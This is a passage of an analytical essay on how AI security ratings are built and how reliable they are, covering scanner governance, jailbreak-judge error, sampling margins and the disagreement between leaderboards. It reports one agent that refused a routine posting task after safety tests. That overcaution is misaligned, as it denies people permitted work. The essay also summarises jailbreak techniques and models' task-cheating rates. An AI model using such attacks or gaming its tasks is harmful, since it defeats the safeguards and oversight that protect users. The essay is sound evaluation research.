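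The new weights create a more immediate problem for a buyer with a fixed minimum score. Hugging Face suggested 75 as an example minimum for purchasing. The invented model clears that by more than seven points under the old weights and by 1.4 under the new ones, so if a hospital adopted the rule in 2025, its rule would now be stricter, though it never decided to change it. Publishing both totals for a while would let buyers see which changes came from the weights.

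Excessive agency is also hard to score, because a system that refuses to do anything never exceeds its limits. Reavis (2026), in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, reports that after repeated adversarial safety tests, one of the foundation's own agents refused to post to a community platform, a routine task it had done for weeks. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that a high score for excessive agency means little unless the rater also checks that the system still does its job.

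### Five conditions for a scanner

According to Catteddu, an organisation that wants its scanner to count towards RiskRubric scores must:

- implement the set of indicators for at least one type of product (models, MCP servers or agents);
- keep the raw test artefacts, such as prompts and answers, for audit;
- declare which version of the method it uses;
- disclose when it is scoring its own product or an affiliate's;
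- produce stable scores when it tests the same target again, "within reasonable bounds".

These are real improvements. An operator that keeps its records can't just assert that a disputed answer was harmful, and a declared version would let the hospital see that 82.25 and 76.4 came from different formulas. But several of the conditions depend on details that Catteddu's announcement leaves open.

Keeping records for audit only helps if someone audits them, and the announcement names no auditor, no schedule and no penalty for an operator whose records don't support its scores. The Alliance could inspect the records itself, but it needs the operators' cooperation to have any ratings at all, so it would be reluctant to expel one of three. A developer would inspect them eagerly, but mainly to find mistakes that had lowered its own score. An outside body that accredits operators would have neither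 problem, although it would cost money. The Alliance could start more cheaply by drawing a random sample of judged answers from each scanner every quarter, having people mark them again without seeing the original verdicts, and publishing how often the two verdicts differed.

The stability condition needs to specify how much a score may vary. Model 1, the hospital's B-rated model, scored 89.2, just below the 90 needed for an A. If "reasonable bounds" means five points either way, a scanner could give Model 1 an A one day and a B the next and still qualify. If it means half a point, many scanners would struggle to qualify because models' answers vary randomly. Tumeryk's chief executive, Rohit Valia, told SecurityWeek that these answers are "non-deterministic".

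A strict limit could also encourage worse tests. The easiest way to get stable scores is to send a fixed list of prompts with the model's randomness turned down. An adaptive attack like Snyk's is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but its results will usually be less stable because it takes a different route each time. A scanner with a bad judge can also produce stable scores, since it makes the same mistake on every run. The Alliance could avoid some of these problems by letting operators average several runs and asking them to publish the spread instead of meeting one fixed limit.

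As Catteddu words it, the disclosure condition covers an operator's own products and those of its affiliates. It would usefully require a warning if a scanner company rated its own agent, but it doesn't cover customers' products, and at least one of the three operators wants to sell to the companies it scores.

### Tumeryk's two roles

Valia co-wrote the *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper*, and Tumeryk will produce scores under it. CIO Influence's *Tumeryk Partners with Cloud Security Alliance, Co-Authors Industry AI Risk Framework* credits the company with a "key role" in developing the scoring model. Tumeryk announced both roles, and Tarre (2026) reported them the same month in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring*.

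PointGuard AI is in a similar position. It helped define the MCP server indicators in an appendix to the concept paper, and it plans to contribute its own assessments of these servers to RiskRubric.

The Alliance has good reason to involve such companies. Someone who has never run a scanner could easily write indicators that scanners can't measure, or that cost too much to measure on hundreds of products. PointGuard has been testing more than 20,000 public MCP servers, and few people outside the security industry have comparable experience. If the Alliance excluded everyone with a commercial interest, it would probably lose most of the people who know how these tests go wrong. Publishing the method also lets competitors see what Tumeryk helped write and object to it.

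Valia could favor Tumeryk's scanner without acting in bad faith, because he knows what it measures well and those measurements will naturally seem important to him. If they become the official indicators, Tumeryk can qualify with little work while a competitor has to rebuild its product. Worse for buyers, whatever Tumeryk's scanner overlooks may also be missing from the official method, and then every other scanner that follows it will miss the same things. The three scanners the Alliance brought in would then assess models from nearly the same viewpoint.

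Tumeryk's other business makes this more serious. In June 2026 it opened a trial version of a service that produces RiskRubric assessments for businesses, regulators, technology vendors and AI developers. Tumeryk can therefore assess a model privately for its developer while also scoring models for the public site. Developers could also submit models to the first version of RiskRubric, but it rated public models whether or not they did. Tumeryk hasn't made clear whether an assessment requested by a developer can count towards the public score. If it can, developers have a reason to choose the most lenient scanner, just as bond issuers could choose the most lenient of three rating agencies.

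Tumeryk also sells AI Trust Manager, a product that monitors AI applications and fixes problems in them. So it helps write the test, runs it, offers private assessments to the companies that take it, and sells a fix to those that score badly. Any one of these roles would be unremarkable in this industry, but together they give Tumeryk more influence over a score than any other party except the Alliance.

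The Alliance could keep the scanner companies' expertise and reduce their conflict of interest by letting them propose and explain indicators, while people who don't run scanners vote on which to adopt. American heart specialists already separate discussion from voting this way. In 2025 Reavis wanted the Alliance's working groups to govern the scoring, and a working group could apply such a rule. Instead, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's June 2026 press release, *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), the three scanner companies are leading the evolution of version 2.

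The CSAI Foundation, which owns the RiskRubric scheme, has interests of its own. The security companies Rubrik, Qualys and Zscaler fund it, along with the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and an advisory committee includes people from leading AI developers whose models RiskRubric grades. No evidence suggests that any of them influenced a weight or an indicator. But a disclosure rule that applies only to scanners does not cover the foundation, which sets the weights, and moving a few percentage points between pillars can change more grades than one lenient scanner could.

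### How much three scanners are worth

Version 2 will attach to each score a confidence index based on how many distinct scanners contributed. A score from three scanners deserves more trust than a score from one, but how much more depends on whether the scanners make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each scanner's score typically misses the true value by 6 points (the standard deviation of its error). If the errors of three scanners are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the average typically misses by 6/√3, or about 3.5 points. If the errors are correlated, they cancel less. For *k* scanners whose errors each have variance σ² and correlate with each other at ρ, the variance of the average is:

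σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

The average of *n* fully independent scanners would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent scanners that the group is really worth:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Three scanners whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 3/2.4, or 1.25, independent scanners. They reduce the typical error from 6 points to about 5.4. A reader who saw "three scanners" might have expected 3.5, which would require independent errors. Adding more scanners of the same kind barely reduces the error further.

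| Correlation between errors | Three scanners are worth | Ten scanners are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.70 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.7 correlation is invented, and the Alliance has not published a real figure. The real one could be fairly high, because the scanners will share a set of indicators, may draw on the same public collections of jailbreaks, and may use similar language models as judges. But three separate companies will presumably write many of their own attacks, which should lower the correlation.

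To find ρ, the Alliance needs to test whether the scanners make the same mistakes, using models whose weaknesses it already knows. Agreement alone isn't enough, because two perfect scanners would also always agree. The Alliance could build a few test models with deliberate flaws, mix them in with ordinary ones, and see which scanners miss the same flaws. It could then base the confidence index on the effective number instead of the raw count.

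Some errors would remain however many scanners were used. If the shared method leaves out a kind of harm, as the MLCommons benchmark leaves out medical advice, every scanner will miss it, and their agreement will make the score look more reliable than it is. Catteddu hopes to gain diversity without losing comparability, but the two conflict to some extent, because letting scanners depart from the shared method makes their mistakes coincide less but also makes their scores harder to compare. A reasonable compromise would be to give every operator the same definition of a failure and require each to use its own attacks and judge.

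Many products won't have three scanners, because each scanner is only required to cover one type of product. PointGuard describes its contribution only in terms of MCP servers. If it stays with those, the hospital's two models can have at most two of the current scanners, Deloitte Italy's and Tumeryk's. At a correlation of 0.7, two scanners provide as much information as 1.18 independent ones.

The Alliance also has to decide what to do when scanners disagree. Suppose three scanners give a model 88, 86 and 60 for security. The average of 78 makes the model look mediocre, with no particular problem. But if the third scanner gave it 60 because it found an attack that the other two never tried, their high scores don't show that the model can resist that attack. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the hospital would learn more from the lowest score and a description of the attack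 than from the average.

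## How large are the errors in the measurements behind a score?

The typical error of 6 points per scanner in that example is invented. Some of a real scanner's error comes from the judge that marks the answers, the number of prompts, and the rule for what counts as a success. Researchers have measured these errors, mostly on academic tests instead of commercial ratings, and several are much larger than 6 points.

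### The judge

Recall is the share of harmful answers that a judge marks as harmful, so a judge with low recall makes a model look safer than it is. Precision is the share of answers marked harmful that really are harmful. When it is low, many of the answers counted against the model are harmless.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four automated judges on 596 answers that three people had already labelled. One judge was a classifier trained only to sort answers into harmful and harmless. The other three were general language models instructed to act as judges. The table adds two columns calculated from Gao's figures: the false-positive rate (the share of harmless answers that a judge marks as harmful) and the attack success rate that each judge would have reported.

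| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

The same answers could give a model an attack success rate of 3% or 53%. But the three language models are small and date from 2024, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a careful operator should do better.

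Some newer tests find better judges. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 200 answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 93% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 91%. Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model than GPT-4o-mini, agreed on only 82%, so operators can't assume that a newer judge will be better. GPT-4o-mini missed 13 of the 112 harmful answers and wrongly flagged one of the 88 harmless ones, which gives a recall of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of about 1%. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 also agreed closely with a human annotator, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

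Judges do much worse on difficult answers. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected more than 6,600 human labels for answers from four models under attack. They tested four judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Three were right 51% to 59% of the time. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's test, was 45% accurate on one model's answers to plain harmful requests.

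The two studies selected answers differently, which probably explains much of the gap. Gao used a dataset that the classifier's own developers had built to validate it. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Their result therefore shows that judges perform close to chance on flagged answers, not on a whole test. But when a model refuses most requests, the flagged answers largely determine its score.

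The same study suggests that several judges will often fail to correct each other's errors. When all the other judges had marked an answer wrongly, three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time.

The wording of a judge's instructions can also change a score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested twelve wordings with one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping the definition of harm the same. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although the answers themselves never changed. For GPT-4.1, the range was only 3.2% to 5.2%. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which wording was most accurate.

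### From the true rate to the reported one

A judge reports the harmful answers it catches plus the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

If attacks succeed 20% of the time, a judge with a recall of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 5% will report a success rate of 0.65 × 20% + 5% × 80%, or 17%. This is close to the true rate only because the judge's false alarms offset most of the successful attacks it misses. A judge with a recall of 0.06 and a false-positive rate of 1% will report 2%, a tenth of the true rate.

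Rearranging the equation gives a correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For the two judges above, this formula gives 12/60 and 1/5, both 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. To use it, an operator needs people to label a sample of answers to estimate the judge's recall and false-positive rate. Those rates must also hold for the answers in the actual test, and recall must be higher than the false-positive rate. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, about 200 labelled answers are enough to estimate the true rate to within five percentage points. One person could label that many in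 a few days.

When the judge is poor, a small error in its estimated false-positive rate can change the corrected rate a lot. An operator might estimate the 1% false-positive rate from 200 harmless answers, two of which the judge flagged. One more flag would have lowered the corrected rate from 20% to 11%, and one fewer would have raised it to 27%. When the reported rate is zero, the formula gives no usable estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) concludes that, without human labels, a 0% from a low-recall judge puts no limit on the true rate.

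Gao suggests a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but, as Gao acknowledges, doesn't account for harm the judge missed. For Phi-3.5-mini, it would lower the reported rate from 36% to 29%, further from the true rate of 45%.

Precision also changes with how common harm is, so an operator can't measure it on one model and use it to correct another model's score. In Gao's sample, where 45% of answers were harmful, the classifier's precision was 0.835. For a model whose true rate was 5%, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce a reported rate of 20%, and only about a quarter of the flagged answers would be harmful. Multiplying the reported rate by 0.835 would still give 17%, more than three times the true rate. This particularly affects ratings of strong models, because most of their answers are harmless and the judge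 can mistake some of those for harmful ones.

### How many prompts

Even with a perfect judge, a test uses a limited number of prompts, and a different set would have given a somewhat different result. If a test of *n* prompts gives an attack success rate of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A 10% rate on 200 prompts has a margin of error of about four points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 6% to 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

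The margin of error on the difference between two models is larger still. If two models score 10% and 12% on separate sets of 200 prompts, the two-point gap has a margin of about six points. The operator would need about 1,900 prompts per model to reduce that margin to two points. Many neighbouring ranks on a leaderboard built from a few hundred prompts are therefore statistically indistinguishable.

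The hospital's two models had attack success rates of 12% and 5%. The seven-point gap has a margin of error of 5.4 points, so Model 2 is probably more secure, if the judge is right. But their overall scores were 89.2 and 90.2, and security counts for 60% of each. The error in security alone gives that one-point gap a margin of error of more than three points, so the B and the A are statistically tied.

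An operator can do better by sending both models the same prompts and looking only at those where the results differ. Let *b* be the number of prompts that succeeded only against Model 1, and *c* the number that succeeded only against Model 2. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, calculates (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), and a value above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If all ten prompts that worked on Model 2 also worked on Model 1, *b* is 14, *c* is 0 and the result is 14. If no prompt worked on both, *b* is 24, *c* is 10 and the result is 5.8.

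The 5.8 would pass the threshold for a single comparison, but a leaderboard involves many. Ten models form 45 pairs, and about two of those pairs would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if all ten models were equally secure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which compares ten models, divides the threshold by 45 for this reason. Under that rule, the cutoff for the hospital's pair would be between 10 and 11, so 14 would pass and 5.8 would fail.

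These margins are too small if the prompts resemble each other. An operator that writes ten versions of each of 100 requests has 1,000 prompts, but the versions tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than 1,000 separate requests. The model's randomness also adds variation. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran the same prompts 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and found that a single run disagreed with the majority verdict on about 7.5% of them. These disagreements partly cancel out over a whole test, but they make any single disputed answer weak evidence.

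Using more prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. With 10,000 prompts, the size of CalypsoAI's monthly set, the margin of error on a 10% rate falls to 0.6 percentage points. But if the judge has a recall of 0.06, it misses 94% of the cases it should flag, and the measured rate will still be wrong.

### What counts as a success

An attack with a 2% chance of success per try has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. So one rater could report 2% and another 87% for the same model without either making a mistake.

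The 87% figure holds only if every prompt has the same 2% chance of working on each try. If 2% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, the average per try is still 2%, but the share that work at least once stays at 2% however often the operator repeats them. Most models will fall between these extremes, so a buyer can't convert a one-try rate into a 100-try rate without results for each prompt. For example, when Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2, released in 2023, the average success rate per try stayed near 20% under most randomness settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the randomness, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

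Repeating a request also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would report a success for about 39.5% of requests tried 50 times each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

In their experiment, they sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at a common default randomness setting. After one try, none of the requests had succeeded. After 100 tries, a judge that checks only for stock refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text as success. A language-model judge gave 50%, and an informal check by one of the researchers gave about 42%. Retrying did expose a weakness, but the refusal-phrase judge made it look more than twice as large as the informal check did.

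The right number of tries to test depends on the attacker. Someone typing into the hospital's patient portal can try 100 times unless the hospital limits them, while someone who hides instructions in a single referral letter may get only one try. A rating that reports results for both one try and 100 tries would cover both cases.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They treat a success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. Doctors use a trial mainly to learn about future patients, and a buyer likewise uses results from 200 test prompts mainly to learn about future attacks. To know what a rate estimates, a reader has to know which harmful goals the attacker might have, what counts as success, and what the attacker can do, including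 how many attempts they get.

They conclude that two rates can be meaningfully compared if two conditions are met. "Conceptual coherence" means that the quantities behind the rates are comparable. Comparing a one-try rate with a 100-try rate fails this condition, like calling one drug superior because its two-year survival rate is higher than another drug's three-year rate. "Measurement validity" means that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure. This condition fails if the judge is bad or if the "harmful" requests are actually harmless.

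A judge may make different mistakes on different models' answers, so using the same judge for every model is not enough to make their scores comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models whose true attack success rate is 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, so an operator that checked only overall accuracy would miss the problem. Those figures imply that the judge recognizes 76% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

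They also cite a real reversal, from an earlier study that attacked two Anthropic models released in 2024. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. A buyer comparing these rates would have chosen Haiku under the rule-based judge and Sonnet under ChatGPT.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight judges the same answers from Llama 2 7B (2023) and Llama 3 8B (2024). Human labels put the two models almost level, at 4.2% and 5.0%. OpenAI's moderation tool reported 3.5% and 7.7%, mostly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 3 lower, at 1.9% against 4.4% for Llama 2, because it missed many of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. The HarmBench gap could be due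 to chance, and one person did all the labelling, but six of the eight judges also put the models within a percentage point of each other.

Some of these disagreements are about definitions, and more accurate judges wouldn't remove them. In one case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Some judges flagged it for violence and others dismissed it as parody, and nobody can say which were right without a definition of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition, while 23 gave none.

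Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gap when they compared attacks instead of models. They tested eight kinds of attack on three small models, two from 2023 and one from 2025. One kind, which relied on translation, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the refusal-phrase judge and 2.7% according to the language-model judge, so it ranked first under one judge and last under the other. Of the 50 final answers they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. When the researchers changed how many tries two other attacks got and how the attacks used them, one attack's 32-point lead over the other became a 50-point deficit. They didn't repeat the full experiment, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but random variation is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

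These errors matter when comparing rates, but a single working attack still proves that a weakness exists, and a developer can fix it without knowing the rate.

### When a ranking survives

A rater could reply that buyers mostly need the order of the models, and that a judge's mistakes won't change the order if they affect every model equally. This is correct under a fairly strict condition. The reported rate can be rewritten as:

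reported rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true rate

If recall and the false-positive rate are the same for every model, and recall is the higher of the two, a model with a higher true rate will always have a higher expected reported rate. But the gap between models shrinks, which can make a real difference too small to detect. With a recall of 0.65 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the hospital's models would go from 12% and 5% to 12.2% and 8.0%. The gap falls from 7 points to 4.2, which is less than the gap's margin of error on 200 prompts, now about six points.

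Several studies support the view that measurement errors rarely change the ranking of models that are far apart. In *UniSAFE* (2026), human annotators and three automated judges ranked the tested models in the same order. *KSAFE-MM* (2026) combined the verdicts of two judges in four ways. On one set of prompts, the average attack success rate ranged from 13.8% to 30.9% depending on the method, but the most and least vulnerable models stayed the same. Across Zhang's twelve sets of instructions, DeepSeek V3 was almost always the least safe model and MiniMax M2 the safest.

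The middle of the ranking is less reliable. Zhang repeatedly resampled the test requests, and in 84% of the samples at least two of the twelve wordings put GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in different orders. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) combined the prompts from five benchmarks with the scoring methods from the same five, and ranked 13 open models under the combinations that could distinguish them. One version of Google's Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest, while a model that its developers had adapted for finance moved across nine positions. Changing the scoring method generally affected the results more than changing the prompts, although this finding is tentative with only 13 models.

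The reply also covers only the judge's errors. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) sent models the same attack text by two routes. Ranking the models by the worse of their two results, instead of by the usual route alone, changed the order of 15 of 78 pairs. Both rankings could be correct for different attackers.

Correcting a ranking with the formula can make it worse if the operator uses one estimate of the judge's errors for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) showed this with exam questions whose right answers are known. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Estimating the judge's errors separately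 for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but with this formula the remaining uncertainty was too wide to be useful. Another method that also used separate labels for each model got the direction right but overstated the gap.

Security judges can fail in the same way, even when their error rates differ only slightly between models. If the judge's false-positive rate were 5% on Model 1 and 10% on Model 2, with a recall of 0.65 on both, the hospital would see 12.2% for Model 1 and 12.8% for Model 2, and would choose the less secure model. The operator would need people to check more than 200 harmless answers from each model to detect a difference of that size in the false-positive rates.

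## Do different ratings of the same model agree?

A judge's errors could lead the hospital to choose the less secure model, so a second rating would be useful. If the hospital looks up Model 1 on another leaderboard and finds a much lower score, one rater may have made a mistake, or the two may have tested different things. The hospital can't tell which without knowing how each rating works.

### Five designs

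The table compares five ratings that operators were publishing in late 2026.

| Rating | Harms covered | Model settings | Attacks | Unit | Penalty for refusing harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5's CASI | Harmful or policy-violating output | Vary by entry, such as "High" or "Max Effort" | Common jailbreaks and prompt injections | Score out of 100, adjusted for attack complexity | None known |
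| Cisco's LLM Security Leaderboard | Harmful or malicious output, sorted by Cisco's own framework | Base models, no added guardrails | Single messages and longer conversations | Percentage resisted | None known |
| FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; hacking | Developers' own services, mostly at high reasoning levels | Fixed combinations of known jailbreak techniques | Dollars per universal jailbreak | No |
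| Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker | Nine areas, including weapons, manipulation and loss of control | Chat models or agents, depending on the benchmark | Jailbreaks and prompt injections, many from contests; ordinary tasks for cheating | A percentage for each benchmark | None known |
| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Hacking, weapons, self-harm, child safety | Closed models through the developer's service, open ones without filters | Four public test sets and one of its own | Weighted average of two rates | Yes |

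Most ratings can't be compared directly because they use different units. On its weapons benchmarks, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which for GPT-6.2 Sol was 2.3% for chemical weapons and 3.3% for biological ones. FAR.AI counts only universal jailbreaks, which must work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. If one attempt in forty succeeded against a model, Gray Swan would report a 2.5% success rate, but FAR.AI might still find no universal jailbreak.

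Cisco's score is the plain average of two resistance rates, one for single messages and one for longer conversations. A model that resists 95% of single messages but only 55% of conversations scores 75, the same as a model that resists 75% of both, and Cisco labels both "Good". The first model would be a poor choice for a hospital's patient portal where people can chat for as long as they like. Sambamoorthy and colleagues found that some models were particularly weak against attackers who build rapport before asking for anything harmful. Cisco also publishes the two rates separately, and the hospital should look at those.

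For CASI, F5 looks for the successful attack that needs the least computing power, which it calls the model's "Defensive Breaking Point". F5's *introducing the casi leaderboards* describes a separate Agentic Resistance Score, for which teams of AI agents probe a model, learn from its answers and adapt. A high CASI is therefore evidence that a model resists common attacks, while the Agentic Resistance Score is more relevant to a buyer worried about a persistent attacker.

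Only Artificial Analysis clearly lowers a model's score for refusing harmless requests. It points out that without such a penalty, a model that refused everything would rank first. One of its five evaluations adapts FORTRESS, which, according to Scale Labs, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart.

This penalty could easily reverse the hospital's choice. Model 2 resists 95% of attacks and Model 1 resists 88%. Suppose Model 2 achieves this partly by refusing too readily, and answers only 70% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking what dose of a painkiller is lethal. Model 1 answers 95% of them. If refusing harmful requests counts for two thirds of the score and answering harmless questions for one third (invented weights), Model 1 gets 90.3 and Model 2 gets 86.7. A rater that ignored harmless questions would rank Model 2 first, and both raters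 would be right about what they measured.

### FAR.AI's result

FAR.AI tested four flagship models in July 2026. It collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, such as giving the model a persona, encoding the request or asking the model to fill the gaps in a fictitious technical manual. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

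Running every attack on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so FAR.AI filtered the attacks in three rounds. In each domain, an attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones. FAR.AI ran the remaining attacks on the domain's full set of 72 requests and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
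|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The first two dollar figures are what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. For the $14,000 figure, FAR.AI had found no jailbreaks to divide by, so it used a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If *n* random tries all fail, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/*n*, or 0.3% for 1,000 tries. FAR.AI converted such a bound into dollars, so the $14,000 estimates the least an attacker would have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists.

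It applies only to someone who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. It says these attacks are particularly effective against the most robust models.

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be sampling error. Claude and GPT did better even though FAR.AI ran them at a medium reasoning level in the first round and ran Grok and Gemini at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have narrowed the gap.

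FAR.AI also calculated the costs in several other ways. The order of the models never changed, but the order of the domains did. By the headline method, Grok's weakest domain was hacking, at $24 per jailbreak. By another method, which discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak works reliably, hacking was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206, and chemical weapons was the cheapest, at $102.

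Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, obscures this by saying that a $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". The full *AI Security Leaderboard* report counts a jailbreak towards the $58 figure if it is universal in even one domain.

The four-way tie in biology is also weaker evidence than it looks, because FAR.AI's automated judge missed a third of the real successes there. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that always succeeded would score only about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The judge can't have missed that many for every attack, since ten expert attacks had cleared the bar in biology against the older Grok 4.3. But it may still have missed some universal jailbreaks.

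### Grok in two ratings

Grok 4.7 High is third in F5 Labs' late-2026 table with a CASI of 93.31, just ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. A different version of Grok came last in FAR.AI's tests. Because the two raters also used different tests, the contrast is worth investigating but doesn't prove that either made an error.

One possible explanation is that Grok improved. FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted report before publishing, so Grok's developer, xAI, had the information it needed to fix the weaknesses. A single update can also change the results a lot. Expert attacks in biology succeeded on Grok 4.3 but not on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains had at least as many universal jailbreaks as before.

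Another explanation is that Grok 4.7 High resists most common attacks, which is what CASI measures, but has weak spots in the domains that FAR.AI tests. Both could be partly true.

FAR.AI and F5 could find out by each testing the version the other tested. If Grok 4.5 gets a low CASI score and FAR.AI finds few universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.7 High, the model probably improved. If Grok 4.5 also scores around 93, the two tests give conflicting results for the same model, and someone should find out why. Testing Grok 4.7 High would be cheap for FAR.AI, whose random search on Grok 4.5 cost less than $4,000. F5 may not need to run anything, because it tests new models regularly and may already have a Grok 4.5 score that was too low for its public top ten.

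### Too few models in common

It is hard to measure agreement by comparing how raters rank the same models, because they have often tested different versions. FAR.AI has published results for seven models, including three older ones, and F5's top ten doesn't include the same version of any of them. In Anthropic's Fable line, for example, FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5, F5 lists Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, and Gray Swan's cheating benchmark includes Fable 5.2.

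This rules out any three-way comparison that includes both F5's public table and FAR.AI. Artificial Analysis has evaluated 56 models, so its list almost certainly overlaps with Gray Swan's, and Cisco's may overlap with both. But the raters don't publish a joint table, so a buyer would have to match versions and settings by hand. No group of models has established ranks from three of the five ratings, so there is no three-way correlation to report.

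F5 and Gray Swan both cover at least three of the same models, if small differences in settings don't matter. The table lists each model's CASI score and the cheating rate that Faisal reports from Gray Swan's tracker.

| Model | CASI | Rank of three | Cheating rate | Rank of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 93.31 | 1 | 50.9% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.05 | 2 | 14.1% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.00 | 3 | 4.1% | 1 |

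The order is exactly reversed. Spearman's rank correlation runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, it equals:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The differences in rank are 2, 0 and 2, so ρ is 1 − 48/24, or −1. This means very little, because three models can appear in only six orders, and unrelated ratings would produce a perfect reversal one time in six. The CASI scores are also within 1.31 points of each other, so F5 hardly separates these models. Cheating on tasks is also a different problem from falling for jailbreaks. With ten shared models, a correlation of about 0.65 would be statistically significant, so even a modest increase in the number of models covered by both ratings would be informative.

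Rankings of the same model versions sometimes agree. Gray Swan's newest reports rank GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon in the same order on chemical weapons, biological weapons and cheating. But all three results come from one operator, and the two weapons tests are closely related.

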